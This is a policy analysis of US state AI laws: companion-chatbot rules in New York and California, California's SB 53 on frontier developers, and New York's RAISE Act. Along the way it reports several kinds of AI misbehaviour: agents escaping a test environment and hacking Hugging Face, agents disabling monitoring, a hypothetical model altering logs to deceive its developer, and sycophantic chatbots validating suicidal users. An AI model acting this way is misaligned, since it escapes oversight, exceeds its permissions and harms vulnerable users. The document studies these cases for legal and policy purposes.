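New York acted first, in its May 2025 budget. The provisions came from two 2024 bills, according to their sponsor, state senator Kristen Gonzalez (2025), in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*. California's SB 243 followed in October and took effect on January 1, 2026. The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

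| | New York (2025) | California SB 243 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that simulates a lasting human relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters | AI that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship |
| Notice that it is not human | To every user, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours | To users, if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human |
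| Self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to crisis services | A published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals |
| Minors | No special rules | For known minors: disclosure that it is AI, a break reminder every three hours, and reasonable measures against sexual images and encouragement of sexual conduct |
| Reports to the state | None | Yearly from July 2027, to the Office of Suicide Prevention |
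| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek a court order and up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured can seek a court order and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

New York's definition requires all three features, so it may not cover a chatbot that never asks unprompted emotional questions. California's definition depends on what the system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, according to *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026). Both states exempt customer service bots.

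New Yorkers can't sue under their state's companion chatbot law (Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). California's SB 243 was the first such law with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. But the advocacy group Common Sense Media said industry pressure had weakened it, and called it "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*). An earlier draft would have banned unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, according to BillTrack50's computer-generated summary, *CA SB243* (2025). The final law omits that ban, which addressed a common complaint about social media apps.

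### What the laws took from social media regulation

SB 243's annual report is structured much like the one in AB 587, California's law on content moderation. Under both, a company counts its responses to harmful content and describes its procedures to a state office. SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, and what protocols they have to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation by users". It is unclear what an operator would remove when a user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The word may be left over from content moderation, where companies remove posts. SB 243's reporting requirement should be easier to defend in court than AB 587's, because it doesn't require companies to give their views on political controversies.

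SB 243 also requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", much like a warning label. The Governor of California (2025) announced a package of child safety bills on the day SB 243 became law, including AB 56, on social media warning labels. Both bills rest on the idea that the state should make a company warn children when it exposes them to a harmful product, though this does not show that one bill copied the other.

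The link is much clearer in California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. They will usually rely on an age signal from the user's phone or app store. When there is no signal, such as when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser, they must use the standard in SB 976, the state's 2024 law on addictive feeds. Eichen and Leong quote that standard as having "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor".

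Adam's Law cites SB 976 by section number instead of repeating its words, so software that looks for copied text would miss the connection. The borrowing is unusually complete because, as Eichen and Leong explain, the attorney general's forthcoming rules on age checks for social media will also set the standard for chatbots.

New York did something similar in its own second law, which bans "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. An earlier version allowed age checks by methods "permissible under article forty-five", the state's law on addictive social media feeds, according to a lobbying memo, the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul presented the chatbot law as building on the feeds law.

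Adam's Law also follows a social media precedent in its penalties. Like California's design code, it sets separate maximums "per affected child" for negligent and intentional violations. These are $5,000 and $15,000 in the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), double the design code's maximums.

Some legal weaknesses may carry over too. The Ninth Circuit found the design code's limits on dark patterns too vague to enforce. Adam's Law bans them only in the controls it requires, such as parents' settings, so its ban should be easier to defend.

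### The spread in 2026

State legislators introduced more than 100 companion chatbot bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July 1, according to Brennen. Democrats fully controlled six of the states that acted, and Republicans fully controlled eight. In 2025 only California and New York, both Democratic, had passed such laws. Most of the new laws build on those two, requiring notices that the chatbot is not human and imposing duties concerning self-harm and sexual content. California and New York then each enacted a second law, bringing the 2026 total to at least 16 by December.

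Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. The gap between the parties has since narrowed because California and New York, both Democratic states, have adopted age checks. Colorado, also Democratic, requires operators to estimate users' ages, and its draft rules accept largely the same methods as California's.

Hochul signed New York's second law on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits a dozen features in companion chatbots' interactions with anyone under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include suggesting that the AI is human, implying that it has a relationship with the user, and flattery or sycophancy. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the attorney general can sue, and that the penalties could include shutting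 down the chatbot and destroying data. Few other state laws on harmful content let officials take a whole product off the market.

### Why states followed one another

States can't have learned much from the results of the first laws. In January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 243 took effect, a California committee was considering a bill to strengthen it. Industry groups including TechNet objected that nobody had yet been able to see how the law worked in practice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026). Operators do not have to file their first reports under SB 243 until after July 2027.

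Lawsuits over deaths gave every state a reason to act. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. Character.AI has settled a case over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Hochul gave "too many tragic incidents" as a reason for New York's law (Gioino, 2026, *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action*). Some of the 2026 laws might therefore have passed even if no other state had acted, but the lawsuits would not explain why so many of these laws resemble the first two.

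Federal pressure may have influenced states' decision to focus on chatbots. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court and explore withholding broadband funds, but listed child safety among the areas states should remain free to regulate. Brennen suggests that the order made chatbot laws look safer to pass, but says they would probably have attracted attention anyway.

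Advocacy groups are the best-documented route. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. According to the New York State Senate, the group then worked with Senator Gonzalez and New York's attorney general on the New York bill. That bill builds on AB 1064's language (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of Adam's Law before it passed). Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, called the result "a model for other states to follow" (Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026)).

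Some of these ideas then seem to have returned to California. Two groups told the Assembly committee that they would support Adam's Law if it adopted parts of the New York bill, and the committee suggested aligning the two bills. The final law bars chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming a special relationship with the child. Neither ban appears in the committee's summary of the June draft.

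Emulation is the best-fitting mechanism, but it leaves out the role of a group that worked in both state capitals. A study limited to enacted laws would also miss this route, because the route began with a bill that never became law.

### From a ban to a risk assessment

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of behavior such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or engaging in sexually explicit interactions, even if the chatbot had not yet harmed anyone. SB 1047, the frontier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would similarly have made developers assess whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm" (California Legislature's *SB 1047*). A child safety bill can therefore regulate a model's capabilities as well as its past output.

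Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. The concern is reasonable because a chatbot composes a new reply each time, so even testing thousands of conversations can't prove that none will ever go wrong. Under a strict reading, the bill might have barred minors from every general-purpose chatbot.

After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children, but put it on hold after other advocacy groups objected. Adam's Law built on the measure's framework, which came partly from a company the law regulates. Some of the law's requirements also resemble features that OpenAI had already announced, such as letting parents link to a teenager's account, switch off the chatbot's memory and receive alerts when their child is in distress.

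From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must:

- summarize its tests for each "covered harm", which includes foreseeable physical harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination
- describe its methods, and justify relying only on public benchmarks if it did so
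- take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, and document them

If a company added a voice mode that materially changed how its chatbot works, it would have to do this again before the release. By default, the law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day. On its face, the text removes SB 243's rules for known minors from January 1, 2027, which leaves a six-month gap before most of the new protections begin.

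Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also have an independent auditor check their compliance. The first audits are due by 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can request the full report for cause.

Adam's Law, the chatbot law closest to frontier regulation, appears to take part of its audit clause from SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, rather than from social media law. Both texts require auditors to examine a company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". SB 1047 describes these people as "responsible for ensuring compliance by the developer, its employees, and its contractors", while Adam's Law has "responsible for those controls by the operator, its employees, and its contractors", which is not quite grammatical. The slip looks like a trace of copying,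 like the typo in California's fair trade law, although the language may have passed through another bill first.

Adam's Law requires companies to assess risks before release, but only risks to children. Operators that bar children avoid both the risk assessment and the audit, and even those that allow children do not have to test whether their models could help an adult make a biological weapon.

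The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists two shootings that involved chatbot users who were too old for the protections in Adam's Law. The suspect in a mass shooting at Florida State University was 20 and had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, was 18. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not alerted Canadian police. Adam's Law also contains no duty to warn the police about a planned attack.

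Courts could still block the risk assessment, as they blocked the one in the design code. The committee's staff argue that the First Amendment does not protect what an AI system produces on its own. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody* that technology may weaken the connection between an algorithm's choices and a person's right to speak. The judge in the Setzer case rejected Character.AI's free speech defense, but the case settled, so no higher court will review that ruling. California can also argue that Adam's Law makes businesses test their own product, whereas the design code made them judge other people's material. Companies will reply that they still have to decide which speech is harmful to children.

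### Sycophancy and misalignment

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. It can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies and people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. The committee cites a Stanford study which found that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. After a single sycophantic conversation, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a dispute and more convinced that they were right. Users also trusted sycophantic models more, which gives companies a reason not to reduce sycophancy.

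Sycophancy is a form of misalignment when a developer trains a model to give helpful answers and it learns to flatter users instead. If the company encourages flattery to keep people talking, the model is behaving as intended and the fault lies in the company's aims. The chatbot laws apply in both cases because they regulate what a chatbot tells a child, whatever the cause.

The June draft of Adam's Law defined sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear, where the main aim or result is to keep them engaged. It banned sycophancy likely to impair a user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", words taken from the definition of dark patterns in California's privacy law. In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general had also called sycophantic outputs dark patterns. This approach treats a model's learned habit as a design choice by the company, like a misleading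 button on a website.

The final law instead requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Such praise is easier to recognize than what the draft targeted, but the clause covers less. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that all her classmates are plotting against her, and it calmly agrees. The draft might have covered that reply if it kept her talking, but the final clause probably doesn't, because the chatbot hasn't praised her. New York's ban covers sycophancy as well as flattery, so it may go further.

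Both rules mainly protect minors, though the problem also affects adults. According to a report that the committee cites, OpenAI's own data suggest that about 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. The data don't show that ChatGPT caused these signs.

These rules give companies a reason to measure and correct sycophancy, which is one kind of misalignment, and the tests they develop could be useful elsewhere. But a parent or an auditor can find sycophancy by reading a chatbot's conversations. Checking its conversations with children would be a poor way to discover whether the same model tampers with its developer's monitoring software.

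### Does AI mean chatbots?

The R Street Institute objects that these laws treat AI as if it were only chatbots and the large language models behind them. Future products may not fit definitions written for text-based chat. The institute also warns that bills in Washington, Oregon and Pennsylvania could interrupt AI tools that give real-time help to people with hearing or cognitive difficulties, and that users may come to ignore repeated notices, as they do cookie banners.

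The first two laws, California's and New York's, can apply to more than text. California's definition refers to a "natural language interface", which can include speech, and New York's covers systems that detect emotion in audio or video. But both laws require a conversation with a user, so they do not cover an AI agent that works through a list of software tasks.

Supporters of the laws point to harm that is already happening. More than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners endorsed New York's second law, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which supports the law. The California committee reports that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots. A definition based on conversation is reasonable for a law meant to protect those teenagers, provided it exempts assistive tools. R Street's objection is more persuasive against using these laws as a template for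 AI regulation in general.

These laws apply directly to situation A, in which a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. They do little in situation B, because Adam's Law bars a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt others but does not cover an adult who asks for technical help with an attack. They do not cover the concealed misbehavior in situation C, and Adam's Law expressly exempts chatbots that a company provides only to its own staff.

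## California's SB 53 and the rules for frontier developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train the most capable AI models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state about certain accidents and about risks from models they use only internally. The act does not give the state power to stop a model's release. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. When the bill passed the legislature, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* said that California would become the first state to regulate catastrophic risk.

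### Where the law came from

The safety framework began as a company policy. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company promised to have in place before a model reached each one. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. These promises were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its policy at any time.

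State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, first tried to regulate frontier AI with SB 1047 in 2024. That bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down, and would have banned them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists what SB 53 later left out, including the deployment ban, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board.

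In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 nevertheless kept the 10^26 threshold, but with milder duties.

After the veto, experts convened by Newsom wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would disclose how they manage risks, and outsiders would be able to check. SB 53 started that year as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July Wiener added the transparency duties, which drew on the experts' recommendations, according to the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI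 Project, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

The law firm ZwillGen gives SB 53's threshold as "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same phrase to define which developers had to report to the federal government, and SB 1047 repeated it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before SB 53 made the phrase state law.

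Very little of SB 53 comes from social media law. It resembles AB 587, California's law on content moderation reports, in that both make companies publish their policies and report to a state office. But SB 53 contains no user complaints, content categories, age checks or removal deadlines. It is more like California's 2003 online privacy law, which makes websites post a privacy policy and penalizes them for breaking it. Even this resemblance doesn't show that legislators borrowed from the privacy law, since the companies' own frameworks are a more direct source. The state largely followed the companies it wanted to regulate, unlike in ordinary policy diffusion, where governments copy each other.

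### Who must do what

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or started to. Such a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $100 million could therefore train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties, unless a company that controls it brings their combined revenue above the threshold.

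| Duty | Who | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | The public, with some redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, with some redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services |
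| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | The Office of Emergency Services |

The safety framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased models, and its use of outside assessors. It must also cover risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. None of the state laws on harmful content requires companies to report on that risk.

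The act lets each developer decide the substance of its framework. Brookings describes the frameworks as including independent assessments, but the act only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. A company that sets a high threshold for danger, or promises few safeguards, can comply more easily than a cautious competitor.

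SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, so Stanford Law School understates the act when it concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". Companies can change their frameworks, but they must publish the change and give a reason. The act has the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues wanted for frontier AI, but gives officials fewer ways to monitor how developers use that flexibility.

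**Transparency reports** must give basic facts such as a model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes. Developers already published much of this in "system cards", the documents that accompany new models, and the act lets them go on doing so. They don't need to publish a report for using a model in-house or making it available to an outside tester, because the act doesn't count either as deployment.

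Internal-use summaries partly fill that gap. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the duty covers "any" assessment, a developer that makes none has nothing to summarize. It would still have to explain in its framework how it assesses such risks, and it would break the law if it promised assessments and didn't carry them out.

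SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer working on a billing system who notices that a model has altered the company's security logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of lawbreaking but may not protect a warning about something dangerous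 but legal.

Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can seek them. They apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, break their own framework, or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face none of these penalties.

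### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53, including its rules on frameworks, assessments and incident reports, depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which has several parts.

- The risk must be "foreseeable and material". A remote possibility that a developer could not reasonably anticipate does not count.
- It must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This includes training a model and using it in-house.
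- The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, but need not be the only cause.
- The possible harm must be on a large scale, with over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damaged and lost property costing above $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the billion.
- The harm must arise from "a single incident". If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would probably not add up to one.

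The model must also do one of three things: provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

These categories treat the two attacks in situation B differently. A model that helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen fits the weapons category, unless the same information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model that helps a hacker break into a hospital's network may fit none of them. The cyberattack category was evidently written for autonomous agents, and here the hacker is directing and supervising the attack. The model is also doing what its user wants.

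Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that the evasion will contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A model that ignores an instruction to stop editing a spreadsheet would not create such a risk, but one that copies itself to an unauthorized server might, depending on what it can do from there.

### When a developer must report

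A critical safety incident is any of four events, each with its own requirement for harm or evidence.

| Event | What must be present |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm resulting from it |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
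| A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to elicit the deception |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. Under SB 53, a developer has no duty to report the theft of its model's weights until someone is hurt, even if the model is extremely dangerous and the thief is a foreign intelligence service.

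Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs. In situation C, the model deceives its developer and subverts monitoring by altering the logs during ordinary work. The developer would still have to decide whether this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The case for reporting would be strong if the model was hiding an attempt to copy its own weights. If it was hiding a failed software test, the developer could reasonably argue that catastrophe had not become more likely, although the same behavior might be dangerous in a more capable model.

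Deceiving a user does not count as a reportable incident, because the deception must be against the developer. Openly breaking through a control does not count either if nobody is injured. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the better a model conceals what it did, the later the state learns of it.

The act requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule is also narrower than summaries of the law suggest. For example, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes it as a faster deadline for notifying the Office of Emergency Services.

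### The hack that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

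The definitions help to explain why. An attack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion could fall only under the deception category, which would require the agents to have deceived OpenAI itself. Breaking into another company's servers does not in itself meet that requirement. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, but OpenAI could have missed those signs even if the agents hid nothing from it.

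Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, and its text supports Wiener on this point. Developers would have had to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The listed incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model. Developers could still have argued about whether the risk had increased, but it would have been hard to justify not reporting an autonomous attack on another company.

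In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Covering models during training would address an ambiguity in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that a model partway through training isn't one yet. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal security controls. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident concerns attacks on third parties, so it would not include an agent sabotaging only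 OpenAI's own systems.

In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among California's tasks. The report treats the act mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. If that is the act's main purpose, the Hugging Face case is a serious failure, because the act let OpenAI decide whether to share the kind of evidence policymakers needed.

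A second case is closer to situation C. According to Boone's description of the attorney general's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether SB 53 required an incident report depends on whether the agents used deception and how much catastrophic risk they demonstrated. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check what a company has filed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized summaries.

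### Does 10^26 operations pick out the right models?

The compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but it works less well as a measure of danger. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026).

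SB 53 counts more than the first training run. It adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A common estimate for the first run is six operations for each of the model's parameters, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

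6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

| Stage | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2.0 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| More reinforcement learning for an update six months later | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |

The original release is 8% below the threshold, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it. The update crosses the threshold and is a frontier model, even though the additional training was only about a fifth as large as the first run. If the developer had counted each stage separately, neither version would have qualified as a frontier model.

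The problem in Kaplan's figures remains under the statute's counting rule. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that Anthropic's figures already include training after the first run. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore below the threshold by a count close to the statute's own. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

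If Nesov is right, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer, but the act's requirements for a framework, transparency reports and incident reports cover only its frontier models. The act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Even if Anthropic voluntarily treated every Claude model the same way, the reporting rules would not apply to most of them.

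A developer might also train a large model for internal use and then train a much smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. If the large model takes 3 × 10^26 operations and the small one 3 × 10^25, the large one is a frontier model. The small one may have many of the same abilities, but it probably isn't a frontier model, because it is a new model rather than a modification of the large one. The act does not mention distillation, so a court or the legislature would have to decide how to count it.

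These examples support Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that size is a poor guide to danger. The threshold may still be useful, because a company able to use 10^26 operations on a model is probably one the state should watch. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones. One fix would be to keep the threshold for identifying developers, then apply the duties to any of a developer's models that perform about as well as its frontier models.

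Another option is to measure capability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance, it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which SB 53's operation count includes. A state would also have to require companies to measure loss on the same text.

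By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider scientific evidence, standards elsewhere, and whether companies could tell in advance that a definition covered them. The department can only advise, and changing the definitions takes a new law. Anthropic's disclosure came four weeks before the first recommendations were due.

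### Could the First Amendment undo it?

Anyone challenging SB 53 could start with the Ninth Circuit's ruling against AB 587, because a safety framework, like the disclosures AB 587 required, involves more than facts. To write one, a company has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Researchers disagree about both, so a court might refuse to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Ninth Circuit has also continued to block the risk assessments in California's design code.

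California has good grounds for distinguishing SB 53 from AB 587 and the design code. Those laws both made companies judge other people's speech. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it tests its own product and protects it from theft, which has little to do with anyone's political views. It also regulates conduct, because a large developer must publish its framework and follow it.

These replies are stronger for some parts of the act than for others. Incident reports look safest, since they state what happened and resemble the accident reports that other industries file. The framework's thresholds for catastrophic risk are more open to challenge, because California chose the definition of catastrophe and requires companies to explain themselves in those terms. A company that considers catastrophic risk science fiction would still have to publish a plan for managing it. But it could say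 in the plan that it considers the risk small, so the compulsion is milder than a warning label worded by the state.

### Enforcement since January 2026

The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

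According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that SB 53 requires so little of companies that breaking it would be "especially embarrassing". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow. A vague promise is hard to break, and a company accused of breaking one can say it meant something else. The attorney general could answer that a framework must be clear enough for the public to understand, or that the company's public description of it was misleading. Until a court rules on such a case, developers have some reason to keep their promises vague.

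Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the act for having no systematic way to check compliance. The organization expects the state to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Midas complaint fits that prediction, since it came from an outside group that had compared OpenAI's documents. The group could compare them only because they were public, and it could not have checked the confidential summaries of internal use in the same way.

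Reason Foundation defends the law's narrow design, arguing that disclosure and incident reporting let the state base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This approach works only if the reporting duty captures those risks, and it did not capture one of them, the Hugging Face hack.

When California did go to court, it relied on older laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September, then subpoenaed it for more information about the security of its models (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Bonta sued on November 16. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators full details. OpenAI replied that every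 major AI company faces the same challenge, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, failing to follow them would also violate SB 53, with a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The nuisance claim could achieve more because Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices at issue, and SB 53 provides for neither.

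## How New York, Illinois and Congress took up California's model

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill before California enacted SB 53, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. In 2026 Illinois combined the two laws and added yearly outside audits. Members of Congress have since drafted federal versions that would keep much of the states' approach but could override the state laws.

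### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on condition that it be changed. The legislature then overhauled it through a chapter amendment, the customary way to make such changes in New York. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

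The table compares the bill with its earlier versions and draws on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI rules up to June 2026. The audits and whistleblower protections date from the first version.

| | Earlier versions of the bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus distilled models costing at least $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
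| Release of high-risk models | Forbidden | No ban |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
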